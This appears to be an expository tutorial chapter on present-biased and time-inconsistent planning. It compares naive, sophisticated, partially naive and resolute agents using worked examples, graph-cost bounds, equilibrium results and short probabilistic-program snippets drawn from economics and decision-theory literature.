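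A sophisticated person never acts later than a naive one with the same preferences. The naive person waits if any later week looks better than now, whereas the sophisticated person waits only if the week in which they would actually act looks better. A biased person tends to do chores too late and take treats too soon, so a push towards acting sooner helps with chores and hurts with treats. O'Donoghue and Rabin found that a small bias can do severe harm only to naive people when costs are immediate, and only to sophisticated people when rewards are immediate.

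These comparisons need a standard for "better", which is hard to choose when one person's selves disagree. O'Donoghue and Rabin mostly use what a person would want for their own future behaviour, with no extra weight on any particular week. In the film example, the verdict doesn't depend on the standard, since even the week-1 self, who values 8 in week 3 at 4, would prefer the naive person's outcome to the 3 it takes. It doesn't wait for that outcome because it knows the week-2 self would see a film before week 3.

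### People who are partly right about themselves

Most people are probably somewhere between fully naive and fully sophisticated. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, define a partially naive person as one who knows their later selves will be biased but underestimates by how much. The person's true parameter is β, but they believe it will be some number between β and 1 in every future period. A sophisticated person believes it will be β, and a naive person believes it will be 1.

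In the program, this belief enters where the planner predicts its next act. To use it, `agent` and `expUtility` need an extra argument for β, and `now` must weight an act by 1 at delay 0 and by β at any later delay. The last two lines inside `later` then become:

```
var nextAct = sample(agent(nextState, 0, believedBeta));
return expUtility(nextState, nextAct, delay + 1, beta);
```

The `nextAct` line now simulates a later self with the β the planner expects it to have, and that simulated self predicts its own successors in the same way. The `return` line still uses the planner's true β. Setting `believedBeta` to `beta` gives the sophisticated planner. Setting it to 1 gives the naive planner's choices if α is large.

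Sarver works out what happens in the term-paper example when the true β is 1/2 and the belief varies.

| Believed β | Week in which the student writes the paper |
|---|---|
| 0.5 to just under 0.615 | 2 |
| 0.615 to just under 0.625 | 1 |
| 0.625 to 1 | 4 |

In the narrow middle band, a mistaken belief gives the best possible result. A student who believes that β will be 0.62 expects to write the paper in week 3 if they reach it, since 8 is less than 0.62 × 13 = 8.06. They also expect to wait in week 2, since 0.62 × 8 = 4.96 is less than 5. They therefore expect that waiting in week 1 would mean writing the paper in week 3 at a cost of 8, which feels like 4, so they write it now for 3. The good result is luck, and a slightly more optimistic student waits until week 4.

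In any single problem, a person whose belief is close enough to the truth behaves exactly like a sophisticated one, but no margin of error is safe in every problem. With the chore that grows by 10 per cent a week and β = 0.9, someone who believes that β will be 0.91 expects next week's self to do the chore, because 0.91 × 1.1 is slightly above 1. They therefore put it off every week, as the naive person does, and end up with a chore of size 142 instead of 1. O'Donoghue and Rabin conclude that economists who assume complete sophistication may go wrong even if people are mostly sophisticated.

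*Choice and Procrastination* also shows that adding a good option can stop a naive person from doing anything. Suppose β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9. Investing in a standard fund takes an effort of 1 and pays 2 in every later period. Investing now is worth 8 and investing next period is worth 7.65, so the person invests now. Then the employer adds a choice of funds that takes an effort of 10 to research but pays 5 in every later period. Researching now is worth 12.5 and researching next period is worth 15.75, which is also more than the standard fund is worth today, so the person plans to do the research next period. The same comparison comes up every period, so the person never invests.

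### Who pays for a commitment device

Someone who foresees a bad choice can try to prevent it. A commitment device is an act that removes or penalises an option that a later self would take. Beth's detour works like one, though it takes two extra steps. O'Donoghue and Rabin give the examples of alcohol clinics and Christmas clubs, which are savings accounts for December spending. They treat the use of such devices as evidence of sophistication, since a naive person would never worry about what tomorrow's self might choose. They also think people are partly naive, because smokers keep failing to quit while predicting that they will have the willpower tomorrow.

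In the film example, the sophisticated person in week 1 gets 3 but would value a guaranteed visit in week 4 at 6.5, so they would pay up to 3.5 for the guarantee. Making it impossible to go in week 3 would be enough. The week-2 self would then compare 5 with 6.5 and wait, and the week-1 self would compare 3 with 6.5 and also wait. The naive person would pay nothing, because they already expect to go in week 4.

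The person who would gain most from a commitment device won't always buy one. In the term-paper example, the sophisticated student will write in week 2, which is the plan the week-1 self likes best, so the week-1 self wouldn't pay for a device. The naive student also expects to write in week 2 and wouldn't pay either, although a week-2 deadline would cut their cost from 13 to 5.

A commitment device that works may cost nothing to use. Suppose a friend agrees to collect a fine of 2 from anyone who buys the gym membership and leaves without exercising. With the fine, exercising is worth −1 in the gym and going home is worth −2, so the person exercises and never pays the fine. At the desk, the whole plan is worth 1, so the sophisticated planner would pay up to 1 for this arrangement.

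Partial naivety can make a commitment device harmful. With β = 1/2 and δ = 1, exercise is still worth −16 + 15 = −1 in the gym. Someone who believes that β will be 0.52 expects it to be worth −16 + 15.6 = −0.4, so they expect a fine of 0.7 to make them exercise. They buy the membership, but once in the gym they prefer the fine, at −0.7, to exercise, at −1. They go home having lost both the fee and the fine. Without the fine, they would have predicted that they would leave without exercising, and would not have bought the membership.

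### The worst case over all possible tasks

The examples so far each have their own structure, so they can't show how badly a planner might do in general. Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, represent a task as a graph. Each node is a state of progress, each edge is an act with a cost, and the person must find a path from the start to the goal. At every node, a naive person plans the path that seems to have the lowest total cost, counting the next edge's cost in full and multiplying all later costs by β. They follow one edge and then plan again.

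In one example, a student on a three-week course has to complete two projects. A week takes 1 unit of effort with no project, 4 with one and 9 with both. Finishing the course is worth 16, but with β = 1/2 and δ = 1, the student values that reward at 8 in any week.

- In week 1, the student does no project and plans to do one in each of the other weeks. This costs 1 + 4/2 + 4/2 = 5, which is less than 8.
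- In week 2, doing one project now and one later costs 4 + 4/2 = 6, while leaving both until week 3 costs 1 + 9/2 = 5.5. The student leaves both.
- In week 3, doing both projects costs 9, which is more than 8, so the student drops out.

If the teacher requires one project by the end of week 2, the student does one project in week 2 and the other in week 3, and passes. A sophisticated student would pass without the deadline, because they would see in week 2 that leaving both projects until week 3 means dropping out.

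Kleinberg and Oren measure the harm from bias by dividing the cost of the path taken by the minimum possible cost. For a naive person, this ratio can grow exponentially with the number of nodes n, but it never exceeds b^(n−2), where b = 1/β. They also show that very high ratios occur only in graphs that contain a large "fan", a series of points at each of which the person can either finish or put off finishing, as with the chore that grows by 10 per cent a week. A task designer can break up a fan with intermediate deadlines.

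Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016) prove in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* that for sophisticated people the ratio is at most b, whatever the size of the graph. The proof works backwards from the goal, assuming at each node that the person's cost from every later node is at most b times the minimum. The person scores each act by b times its immediate cost plus the true cost of what follows, and chooses the act with the lowest score. The first act on the cheapest path scores at most b times the cost of that path, so the chosen act does too. The person's actual cost is no higher than this score, because the score inflates the immediate cost. The bound therefore holds at the present node. In the term-paper example, where b is 2, the sophisticated student's cost is 5/3 of the minimum and the naive student's is 13/3.

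In some graphs, foresight raises the total cost. Suppose b = 2, so immediate costs count double, and there are two ways to finish a task. The first costs 10 now, then either 1 at the next step or 1.9 at the step after. The second costs nothing now and 21.8 later. The naive person scores the first way at 20 + 1 = 21 and takes it, then puts off the last step, for a total cost of 11.9. The sophisticated person foresees this delay and scores the first way at 20 + 1.9 = 21.9, so they choose the second, for a total cost of 21.8. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a sophisticated person's total cost can be almost b times a naive person's.

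When people collect rewards instead of incurring costs, the worst case becomes worse for a sophisticated person than for a naive one. A naive person always collects at least 1/b of the best possible total, while a sophisticated person may collect an exponentially small share. In the film example, the naive person collects 8/13 of the best total and the sophisticated person collects 3/13.

Kleinberg and colleagues also consider people who misjudge their own bias. With costs, people who underestimate it can do as badly as fully naive people, while those who overestimate it have a ratio no higher than the b they believe they have. Overestimating one's bias is therefore much safer than underestimating it even slightly, at least with costs.

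A sophisticated person never starts a task that they will abandon, but their foresight can make them refuse a task when the reward is raised. Suppose b = 2, so that immediate costs feel doubled, and a task starts with a step that costs 3. The person can then finish at a cost of 3, or wait at no cost and finish later at a cost of 5. With a reward of 9, they know that they would abandon the task if they waited, because the last step would feel like 10. They will therefore finish without waiting, so the task feels like 6 + 3 = 9 at the start, and they begin it. With a reward of 10, they know that they would wait and then finish. The task now feels like 6 + 5 = 11 at the start, so they refuse it. They become willing again at a reward of 11.

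The same study compares three kinds of commitment device for sophisticated people who collect rewards. Paying now to increase later rewards solves some problems completely, but in others the person still gets an exponentially small share of the best total. Adding shortcuts that skip over temptations guarantees at least 1/(bn) of the best total. Deleting a fraction 2/k of the edges, for any k above 2, guarantees at least 1/n^k of it. When n is large, this is much better than an exponential loss, but the guarantee is still weak. Deleting a tenth of the edges, for instance, guarantees only 1/n^20.

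### When the person also discounts the long run

All of these graph results assume δ = 1, so a reward in five days counts as much as one in a year. Akagi and Kurashima (2026), in *Delta Matters*, drop this assumption for tasks that consist of steady progress towards a goal, such as exercising for 30 hours in a month. The person gets a reward only if they reach the goal within T steps. Making more progress in a single step takes disproportionately more effort. The person is naive and replans at every step.

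Akagi and Kurashima derive an exact formula for the person's progress. When the cost of a step is the square of the progress made in it, the fraction of the goal reached after step t is 1 − p₁p₂…p_t, unless the person has given up. Here p_i is the share of the remaining work that the person leaves undone at step i. If n steps remain after step i, then

p_i = S/(S + βδ^(n+1)), where S = δ + δ² + … + δ^n.

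With two steps and no discounting, p₁ is 1/2 and the person does half the work in each step. With β = 1/2 and δ = 1, p₁ is 2/3, so the person does a third of the work in the first step. Lowering δ to 0.8 reduces the first step's share to 29 per cent.

The person can then give up partway. Suppose that β = 1/2, δ = 1, the goal is 1 and the reward is 0.8, which feels like 0.4. At the start, the planned effort feels like 1/9 + ½ × 4/9 = 0.33, which is less than 0.4, so the person begins. After a third of the work, the remaining effort feels like 4/9 = 0.44, which is more than 0.4, so the person quits. A sophisticated person would do slightly more at the start, just under 37 per cent, so that the remaining effort would feel like no more than 0.4 and their later self would finish.

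For each δ, a naive person whose β is below a certain threshold will abandon some tasks midway. With squared costs, this threshold is between 0.50 and 0.71 when δ = 1, and between 0.67 and 0.78 when δ = 0.5. Long-run impatience therefore makes present-biased people more likely to give up, although it never causes abandonment by itself.

This lets a task designer exploit naive people. In the example above, the designer gets a third of the work and never pays the reward. Akagi and Kurashima find that exploitative rewards work best when β is small and δ is large, because the person needs to procrastinate but still care about a distant reward. They warn that such rewards could damage people's confidence and their trust in the designer. They also report that exploitative rewards are never worthwhile in a related model with continuous time and hyperbolic discounting. They don't know exactly why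 the models differ, and they have not tested theirs on people's behaviour, so the practical risk is uncertain.

### Do sophisticated people save more?

Saving money resembles both the chore and the film, since it means giving up pleasure now for pleasure later, and each later self can spend what the earlier ones have left. Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024) show in *Who saves more, the naive or the sophisticated agent?* that whether a person who foresees overspending saves more depends on how much they dislike uneven spending.

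In a model by Groneck and colleagues, a person divides a fixed amount of wealth over a limited number of periods. The utility of spending c in a period is c^(1−θ)/(1−θ), or the logarithm of c when θ = 1. A larger θ means a stronger preference for spreading spending evenly. Groneck and colleagues prove that, if the person's preferences are inconsistent, then in every period except the last two the sophisticated person saves a larger share of wealth than the naive one when θ is above 1 and a smaller share when it is below 1. At θ = 1 the two save the same share, as the economist Robert Pollak showed in 1968. These results don't depend on the shape of the discount function.

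In an example with three periods, β = 1/2 and δ = 1, the naive person expects the middle self to split the remaining money equally with the last self, while the sophisticated person knows that the middle self will take more than half.

| θ | Share the middle self will take | Naive person saves in period 1 | Sophisticated person saves in period 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 33.3% | 31.0% |
| 1 | 67% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
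| 2 | 59% | 58.6% | 58.9% |

Knowing that the middle self will overspend gives the person a reason to spend more now, because saved money will do less good, and a reason to save more, because the last self will be poorer. The second reason outweighs the first when the person strongly dislikes having little to spend in the final period, and the two cancel at θ = 1. The differences are slight in this small case, but Groneck and colleagues find that they can be large over a whole lifetime for plausible values of θ.

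Groneck and colleagues asked whether governments could raise savings by making people aware of their inconsistency. Their theorem suggests that such campaigns would help only people with θ above 1, and its proof assumes that people spend a fixed share of their wealth at each age. The result fails when people have risky wages or can't borrow freely, because the amount a person saves then also affects the share their later selves spend.

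## Does self-prediction give a single answer?

So far, each sophisticated planner has had exactly one correct forecast of its later choices. But sometimes several forecasts are consistent with the agent's preferences, and its best action today depends on which one it adopts.

### An agreement no self wants to break

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, treat the agent's selves as players in a game, one for each time step. A policy is an equilibrium if no self, in any situation, could do better by changing its own act while the others kept to the policy. They describe it as a policy that the players could agree on and would never have reason to abandon.

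The gym problem has four policies without randomness, and only one passes this test.

- Buy, then exercise: the self in the gym would rather go home, since 0 is more than −1.
- Buy, then go home: the self at the desk would rather keep its money.
- Don't buy, but exercise if you ever find yourself in the gym: a self that did end up there would go home.
- Don't buy, and go home from the gym: no self wants to change its act.

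The third policy fails because of a choice that would never come up if the agent followed it. The test covers such choices because the self at the desk relies on them when deciding whether to buy. Skalse and Abate call the policies that pass the test "sophisticated".

According to *Intertemporal Choice* (Ericson and Laibson, 2018), Phelps and Pollak first used quasi-hyperbolic weights in 1968 to describe how a generation values the welfare of later generations. The players in that model were different people, and economists later applied the same formula to one person over time.

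If the problem must end within a fixed number of steps, an equilibrium always exists, whatever the discount function. Skalse and Abate prove this by backward induction, sorting the states by the largest number of steps that could remain. A self with one step left has no later selves to predict, so it takes the act with the highest immediate reward. With two steps left, every act leads to a state where the choice is already settled, so each act has a definite value and the self takes the best one. Repeating this back to the start gives a deterministic policy. The recursive program does the same calculation.

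This argument doesn't settle what a self does when two acts are equally good.

### A tie that matters to someone else

Suppose the later self chooses between a reward of 6 immediately and a reward of 12 one step later, and a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + t). The earlier self moves one step before the later self.

| Option | Worth to the later self | Worth to the earlier self |
|---|---|---|
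| 6 at once | 6 | 6/2 = 3 |
| 12 a step later | 12/2 = 6 | 12/3 = 4 |

The earlier self can stop and receive 3.2 or go on and leave the choice to the later self. It should stop if the later self will take the 6 and go on if the later self will wait for the 12. Both policies are equilibria, and the agent's preferences don't favour either, because the later self alone controls the second choice and is indifferent between the 6 and the 12.

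With exponential weights, the tie would not affect the earlier self's choice. If δ = 1/2, the later self again values both options at 6, but the earlier self values both at 3, so it stops for 3.2 however the tie is broken. The tie doesn't affect the naive planner under the original weights either. It expects to wait for the 12, so it values going on at 4 and goes on.

Exact ties are rare, but the sophisticated planner's behaviour changes abruptly at them. If the later reward were 11.9 instead of 12, the later self would take the 6, and continuing would be worth 3 to the earlier self. If it were 12.1, the later self would wait, and continuing would be worth 4.03. A small error in estimating one reward can therefore change what the planner does a step earlier.

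Skalse and Abate use a similar example to prove that a mixture of two sophisticated policies isn't always sophisticated. In the example above, averaging the two equilibria gives an earlier self that stops half the time and a later self that waits half the time. Going on is then worth 3.5, so stopping half the time is a mistake. It follows that no way of scoring acts makes the sophisticated policies exactly those that always take a top-scoring act, although such a score does exist for naive policies.

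One natural rule is to break ties in favour of the earlier self, which here gives the 12. But when there are several earlier selves, they can disagree. Suppose the later self chooses between getting 62 one step later and a package of 11 immediately and 60 two steps later. Both are worth 31 to it. The self one step earlier prefers the 62, by 20.67 to 20.5, while the self two steps earlier prefers the package, by 15.67 to 15.5.

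### Why the program returns one answer anyway

Skalse and Abate get a single answer by convention. They call a sophisticated policy "canonical" if it depends only on the current state and chooses with equal probability among acts that tie for best. They show, again by backward induction, that every problem with a fixed end has exactly one canonical policy.

The softmax program follows the same convention. It gives two acts with equal expected utility equal weights at every α, so the later self waits with probability 1/2. Going on is then worth 3.5 to the earlier self, who goes on 95 per cent of the time at α = 10. Each call to `agent` returns one distribution, computed from later calls that also return one each, so the program can produce only one answer. If stopping paid 3.7, the program would stop, even though going on and receiving the 12, worth 4, would still be an equilibrium.

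The even split also depends on how the modeller lists the acts. Suppose the later self can collect the 12 by bus or by train, and the program lists these as separate acts. The later self then waits with probability 2/3, and going on is worth 3.67. An earlier self that could stop for 3.6 would stop if the two routes were listed as one act, but goes on when they are listed separately, even though no one's options have changed in any way that matters to them.

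### Taking away the last step

Without a last step, the recursion has no base case. If the sophisticated planner can return to a state, `agent` must predict what it will do on the next visit before it can choose what to do on this one, which means calling itself with the same arguments. A cache doesn't help, because the program needs the stored answer before it has computed it. The equilibrium is then the solution of an equation with the policy on both sides.

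Hyperbolic weights add another difficulty because they don't have a finite sum. With weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, a reward of 1 every day is worth 9.8 over the first 10,000 days, and the total grows without limit. Any two plans that give a steady reward forever therefore both have infinite value, and the agent can't rank them by their totals. The modeller can restrict the problem so that expected rewards fade over time, or change the weights. Lattimore and Hutter suggest raising 1 + kt, the denominator of each weight, to a power slightly above 1. With a power of 1.1 and k = 1, a reward of 1 every day is worth about 10.6. Multiplying each original weight by 0.99^t also works, and is equivalent to assuming a 1 per cent chance at every step that the problem ends. The same daily reward is then worth 4.65.

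Given either remedy, Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium exists when the agent has finitely many acts and observations. They cut the problem off after n steps, solve it by backward induction, and repeat this for larger n. They then select a sequence of these solutions that agree on more and more of the early choices. The policy these solutions converge to is an equilibrium of the infinite problem, because what happens after step n matters less and less as n grows. For agents that can act at any moment, they cite earlier positive results in special cases, including one by Peleg and Yaari (1973).

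The proof doesn't show that there is only one equilibrium, and Lattimore and Hutter give an example with exactly two. An agent can cash in an offer once. It is worth 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3, and so on. The agent is a bounded planner with n = 1, so it ignores rewards more than one step away. A naive planner always intends to cash in at the next step and ends up with nothing. A sophisticated planner reasons as follows:

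- If the next self will cash in, waiting is better, because the offer will be worth more.
- If the next self will wait, any later payment is too far away to count, so it is better to cash in now.

Each self therefore does the opposite of the next one. Either the selves at odd steps cash in and the agent gets 1/2, or those at even steps do and it gets 2/3.

One way to make the program run is to count down the steps left from a fixed horizon, but in this example the answer then depends on the horizon. The last self must cash in, so the one before it waits, and the choices alternate back to the start. An even horizon gives 2/3 and an odd one gives 1/2, the same alternation that Sarver found in chores with a deadline. This continues however long the horizon is. A modeller who tried 100 steps and then 102 would get the same result twice and might wrongly conclude that the horizon didn't matter.

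Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first self can choose between the equilibria because it moves first, in which case it would wait for the 2/3. But the self at step 2 could use the same argument to wait for the 3/4 at step 3, and if every self did this, the agent would never cash in. Lattimore and Hutter say that few researchers have studied how the selves might choose an equilibrium, and they see the problem as another reason to prefer consistent discounting.

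### Assuming that the agent always acts the same way

Instead of setting a horizon, a modeller can assume that the policy is stationary, meaning that the agent behaves the same way whenever it is in the same state. The program must then find a single rule for each state that is best when every later self follows it too. Like the horizon, this assumption can determine which answer the program gives.

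In an example from Skalse and Abate, an agent that weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t) can return repeatedly to a fork. One branch gives a reward of 1 immediately, then leads back to the fork two steps later with probability 0.99 and otherwise ends the problem. The other branch gives a reward of 100 after 29 steps and then ends the problem. The problem is certain to end eventually, but it has no fixed last step.

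Going for the 100 is worth 100/30 = 3.33. Taking the 1 on every visit is worth 3.01, so an agent that expected to always take the 1 would go for the 100. But an agent that expected to go for the 100 on its next visit would value taking the 1 first at 1 + 0.99 × 100/32 = 4.09, so it would put off the 100. Neither rule is therefore an equilibrium, and a stationary agent has to choose at random, going for the 100 on about 1.3 per cent of visits, which makes both options worth 3.33.

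Skalse and Abate conclude that every sophisticated policy in this problem is random, but their proof assumes that an agent that goes for the 100 on one visit would also do so on the next. An agent that counts its visits can avoid randomness by going for the 100 on every 34th visit. On that visit, going for the 100 is worth 3.333, and putting it off for another 34 visits is worth 3.326. On any other visit, taking the 1 is worth at least 3.337, because the next attempt at the 100 is at most 33 visits away. So no self wants to deviate, even though the 34th visit differs from the others only in what the selves expect the agent to do on it.

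The count can start anywhere, so there are 34 such equilibria. If the turn for the 100 comes on the first visit, the first self gets 3.33, the same as under the random policy. If it comes on the fourth, the first self gets 4.22. The stationarity assumption rules out all 34 equilibria and leaves the first self with the lowest value that any of them gives.

Allowing randomised policies guarantees that a stationary equilibrium exists in many infinite-horizon problems. *Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes* (Bayraktar, Huang and colleagues, 2023) proves this for a finite number of states and a continuous range of actions, as long as the discounted rewards have a finite sum. With exponential discounting, an agent never needs to randomise, because some deterministic policy does just as well.

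Their proof adds a bonus for unpredictable behaviour to the agent's utility, which makes the best response to the later selves a softmax with α equal to 1 divided by the size of the bonus. They prove that an equilibrium exists for every α, and that these equilibria approach an equilibrium of the original problem as α grows. This agent values its own later randomness, whereas the planner of Evans and colleagues only expects to make mistakes, so the two agree only when α is large.

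### Finding an equilibrium by repeated guessing

Knowing that an equilibrium exists is not enough to compute it. One method for computing it is policy iteration, which starts with a guess about the value of the future and finds the softmax policy that responds to it. It then computes the value of a future in which every self follows that policy, and uses the result as the next guess. *Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency* (2026) studies this method for continuous-time problems with a fixed end.

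Cao and Wang (2026) analyse the case with no final period in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, for discount functions that are averages of exponential ones. If the discounting is strong enough relative to the amount of noise, the loop converges quickly to the only equilibrium. Strong discounting reduces the future's influence on the present choice, so errors in the guess shrink with each round.

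They also give an example in which the loop never settles. An agent is stuck in a bad state that costs 2 per step. At each step it chooses a probability a of leaving for good, which costs a further 4a. The discount weights are the average of 0.99^t and 0.01^t, which is close to quasi-hyperbolic discounting with β = 1/2 and δ = 0.99. The value of α is 100.

- If the agent expects the future to be worth −51, it leaves almost certainly. A future in which every self would leave at once is worth only about −3.04.
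- If it expects −3.04, paying 4 to leave isn't worthwhile, so it stays, with about a 1 per cent chance of leaving at each step. A future like that is worth about −51.

The loop alternates between these two guesses forever. An equilibrium lies between them, with the future worth about −4 and the agent leaving about half the time, but the loop overshoots it each time. If the loop is stopped after a fixed number of rounds, it returns one of the two guesses, depending on whether that number is odd or even.

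## Should the agent stick to its first plan instead?

A resolute planner adopts the plan that is best by its initial preferences and carries it out, even when a later self would rather do something else. The first self therefore decides everything, whereas several forecasts can fit a sophisticated planner's preferences equally well.

### A planner that remembers when it started

The resolute planner plans the same way as the naive one, so `sophisticated` stays `false`. Only `run` changes, because it must track how many steps have passed since the agent made its plan.

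```
var runResolute = function(state, elapsed) {
  if (state === 'end') {
    return [];
  } else {
    var act = sample(agent(state, elapsed));
    return [act].concat(runResolute(leadsTo[act], elapsed + 1));
  }
};
```

`runResolute('desk', 0)` starts the agent at the front desk of the gym with `elapsed` at 0. Buying a membership is worth 1 there, so the agent buys one. One step later `elapsed` is 1, and the program calls `agent('gym', 1)`, which values exercising at 2 and going home at 0, so the agent exercises as planned. The naive planner in the same changing room acts at delay 0, values exercising at −1 and leaves.

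Without noise, the resolute planner's course of action is worth 1 to the self at the desk. The sophisticated planner's is worth 0 and the naive planner's −1. The gap remains when α = 1:

| Planner | Buys | Exercises once inside | Buys and exercises | Average worth to the self at the desk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.18 | −0.32 |
| Sophisticated | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.10 | −0.18 |
| Resolute | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

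The naive and resolute planners both forecast a 60 per cent chance of buying and exercising, but only the resolute planner's forecast is correct.

Under softmax choice, a resolute planner gets more erratic the longer ago it made its plan, because discounting shrinks the differences in expected utility between options. If it had made its plan a hundred steps before reaching the gym, it would exercise little more than half the time. A modeller can prevent this by dividing each expected utility by the discount weight that the original plan gives the present moment, which restores the size of the differences without changing the ranking of the acts.

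Unlike the other two planners, the resolute planner also has to remember how much time has passed since the start. Suppose a person can collect $100 on arriving at an office or $110 a day later, with k = 1, and the arrival day depends on traffic. By the preferences they had at the start, if they arrive on day 5 the $100 is worth 100/6 = 16.7 and the $110 is worth 110/7 = 15.7, so they take the $100. If they arrive on day 15, the values are 6.25 and 6.47, so they wait. Only the arrival day differs between the two cases. Skalse and Abate prove that in some problems no resolute policy can depend on the current state alone, but that a resolute policy always exists if the problem must end within a fixed number of steps.

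Definition 4 is the better formula to take from Skalse and Abate. It requires that after any history of n steps the policy does best by preferences that discount as though the agent were starting at time n. In the preprint, their Definition 7, which scores single acts for the resolute planner, omits the weight d(t) on the immediate reward. As written, it values exercise in the gym at −16 + 30/3 = −6, so the resolute agent would go home. This looks like a slip, because they also state that a resolute policy buys the membership and exercises. With the weight restored, the score is −16/2 + 30/3 = 2.

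Resolute planning removes much of the ambiguity that troubles sophisticated planning. In the tie between 6 at once and 12 a step later, the earlier self prefers the 12, so a resolute planner goes on and waits for it. In Lattimore and Hutter's example of an offer that grows every step, the resolute agent cashes in at step 2 for 2/3. At the fork that offers either a reward of 1 and a return visit or a single 100, it takes the 1 on the first three visits and goes for the 100 on the fourth. Two plans can still tie, but only the first self's preferences count, so it doesn't matter which plan the agent picks.

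### Three conditions that an inconsistent agent cannot all meet

Economists and philosophers have long disputed whether an agent should plan like this. In *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, Lotito starts the history with Strotz's distinction between people who are naive about their later choices and people who foresee them. In 1976 the economist Peter Hammond illustrated the same distinction with someone deciding whether to try an addictive drug. The person would most like to take the drug for a while and stop before it does harm, would next prefer never to start, and would least like to become an addict. Once they have started, though, they would rather continue than stop. The naive person therefore becomes an addict, while the sophisticated person, who foresees this, never starts.

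Neither the naive nor the sophisticated chooser gets the outcome they ranked highest. In 1990 the philosopher Edward McClennen added the resolute chooser, who takes the drug and then stops. The gym problem has the same structure, with exercising in place of stopping. The drug example also shows how much resoluteness can demand, since few people would advise a potential addict to rely on it.

McClennen reached this position by analysing Hammond's principle that acts have value only through their consequences. According to Lotito, McClennen showed that it combines several conditions on choice over time. Three of them matter here.

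- **Dynamic consistency.** The agent later does what it planned to do.
- **Normal-form coincidence.** The agent picks the same plan whether it must take each step in turn or can fix all the steps with a single choice at the start.
- **Separability.** At every point, the agent chooses as it would if the problem began there.

A person who could make one binding choice at the desk would choose to exercise, because that plan is worth 1, but a person whose problem began in the gym would go home. So no agent with these preferences can meet all three conditions, and each planner violates a different one.

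| Planner | Does what it planned | Plans as if one choice could settle everything | Chooses in the gym as a newcomer would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sophisticated | Yes | No | Yes |
| Resolute | Yes | Yes | No |

An exponential discounter meets all three. Hammond writes in the abstract for his 1976 paper, in the University of Warwick's *Rational Individual Choice and Consequentialism*, that under special assumptions naive and sophisticated choice are coherent only when they coincide, which happens when the person's tastes are essentially consistent. So sophistication is one of several ways to cope with the inconsistency, and it has its own drawback.

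### The same dispute about risk

The later arguments are mostly about risk, where preferences can reverse without discounting. McClennen (1990), in *Connections*, presents resolute choice as a solution for agents who do not evaluate options by expected utility theory, and treats Strotz's impatient consumer as a special case.

In Lotito's example, many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, and many of them also prefer a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400. Expected utility theory rules out this combination, because the second pair is the first with each chance of winning multiplied by 0.34.

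Now suppose a draw comes first. The person has a 34 per cent chance of getting to choose between the certain $2,400 and the 33/34 chance of $2,500, and otherwise gets nothing. Before the draw, they prefer to plan on the gamble, which gives them a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 overall. If they win the draw, they prefer the certain $2,400. They can also refuse to enter the draw and instead take a lottery that has a 34 per cent chance of paying $2,401 and otherwise pays $1.

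- The naive person enters, wins or loses the draw, and takes the $2,400 if they can. They end up a dollar worse off in every case than if they had taken the other lottery.
- The sophisticated person foresees this and takes the other lottery.
- The resolute person enters and, on winning the draw, takes the gamble as planned. They get the prospect that they ranked highest at the start.

McClennen concluded that an agent can violate expected utility theory without losing money for nothing or settling for second best, as long as it gives up separability.

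Hammond drew the opposite conclusion. His 1988 paper requires an agent to behave consistently in every part of a decision tree and to make the same choices however the tree is laid out. An agent that meets this standard, and whose behaviour is also continuous, must maximise expected utility. Hammond later restated the requirement to explicitly cover every continuation of a tree as well as the whole. For the person who has won the draw, the continuation contains only the $2,400 and the gamble, so the 66 per cent chance of getting nothing does not affect the choice.

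The economist Mark Machina rejected that step in 1989. He argued that a person who has survived a risk has still borne it, so the risk is "gone in the sense of having been consumed" but still relevant. The winner of the draw should therefore still compare a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 with a 34 per cent chance of $2,400, and take the gamble. Lotito treats Machina's agent and McClennen's resolute chooser as the same kind of agent in different notation.

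### What resolve gains, and for whom

In the gym problem, the sophisticated planner could also reach the outcome worth 1 by buying a commitment device, but it would have to pay for the device. A resolute planner gets the full 1 without buying a device.

This is a gain by the standards of the self at the desk. The self in the gym loses, because it values exercise at −1 and would rather have stayed at home, and the self that enjoys the benefits a step later gains 30. McClennen's case is stronger in problems where every self gains. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's film example, with the halving of future pleasures, the sophisticated person goes in week 1 and gets 3. A resolute person waits until week 4 and gets 13. Compare what each self has to look forward to:

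| Self | Sophisticated person | Resolute person |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 3 | 6.5 |
| Week 2 | 0 | 6.5 |
| Week 3 | 0 | 6.5 |
| Week 4 | 0 | 13 |

All four selves do better under resoluteness than under sophistication. Only the week-3 self could do better still, by going that week and getting 8.

Resolve does not always lead to a better outcome, even by this standard. In the term-paper example, a resolute student who plans in week 1 writes in week 2, just as the sophisticated student does, because the self that makes the plan is already biased.

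David Gauthier and McClennen generalise from cases like the film. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that a rational agent acts on whichever way of deliberating best serves its concerns, which may differ from choosing the best act at every moment. Someone who always picks the best act of the moment sees the week-1 film, while someone who can stick to a good plan sees the week-4 one. They even extend this view to plans whose whole benefit comes from having intended to carry them out, an extension many philosophers find implausible.

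Their argument depends on the agent having lasting concerns. In the film example, all the selves prefer waiting to the sophisticated outcome, so a procedure that makes the agent wait serves them all. In the gym example the selves disagree, so "the procedure that best serves the agent's concerns" has no clear meaning until we decide which self's concerns count. The argument fits a person who cares about fitness throughout and only loses sight of it in the changing room, but the discounting model contains no such lasting concern, only a series of selves with different weights.

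### Why should the later self obey?

The person in the gym has already paid for the membership and now prefers to go home. The gym will not enforce the original plan, and no one else will know if they abandon it. McClennen advises them to "treat evaluation at the initial decision point as dispositive", meaning that the earlier ranking settles the matter. But they can reasonably ask why a ranking they no longer hold should settle anything.

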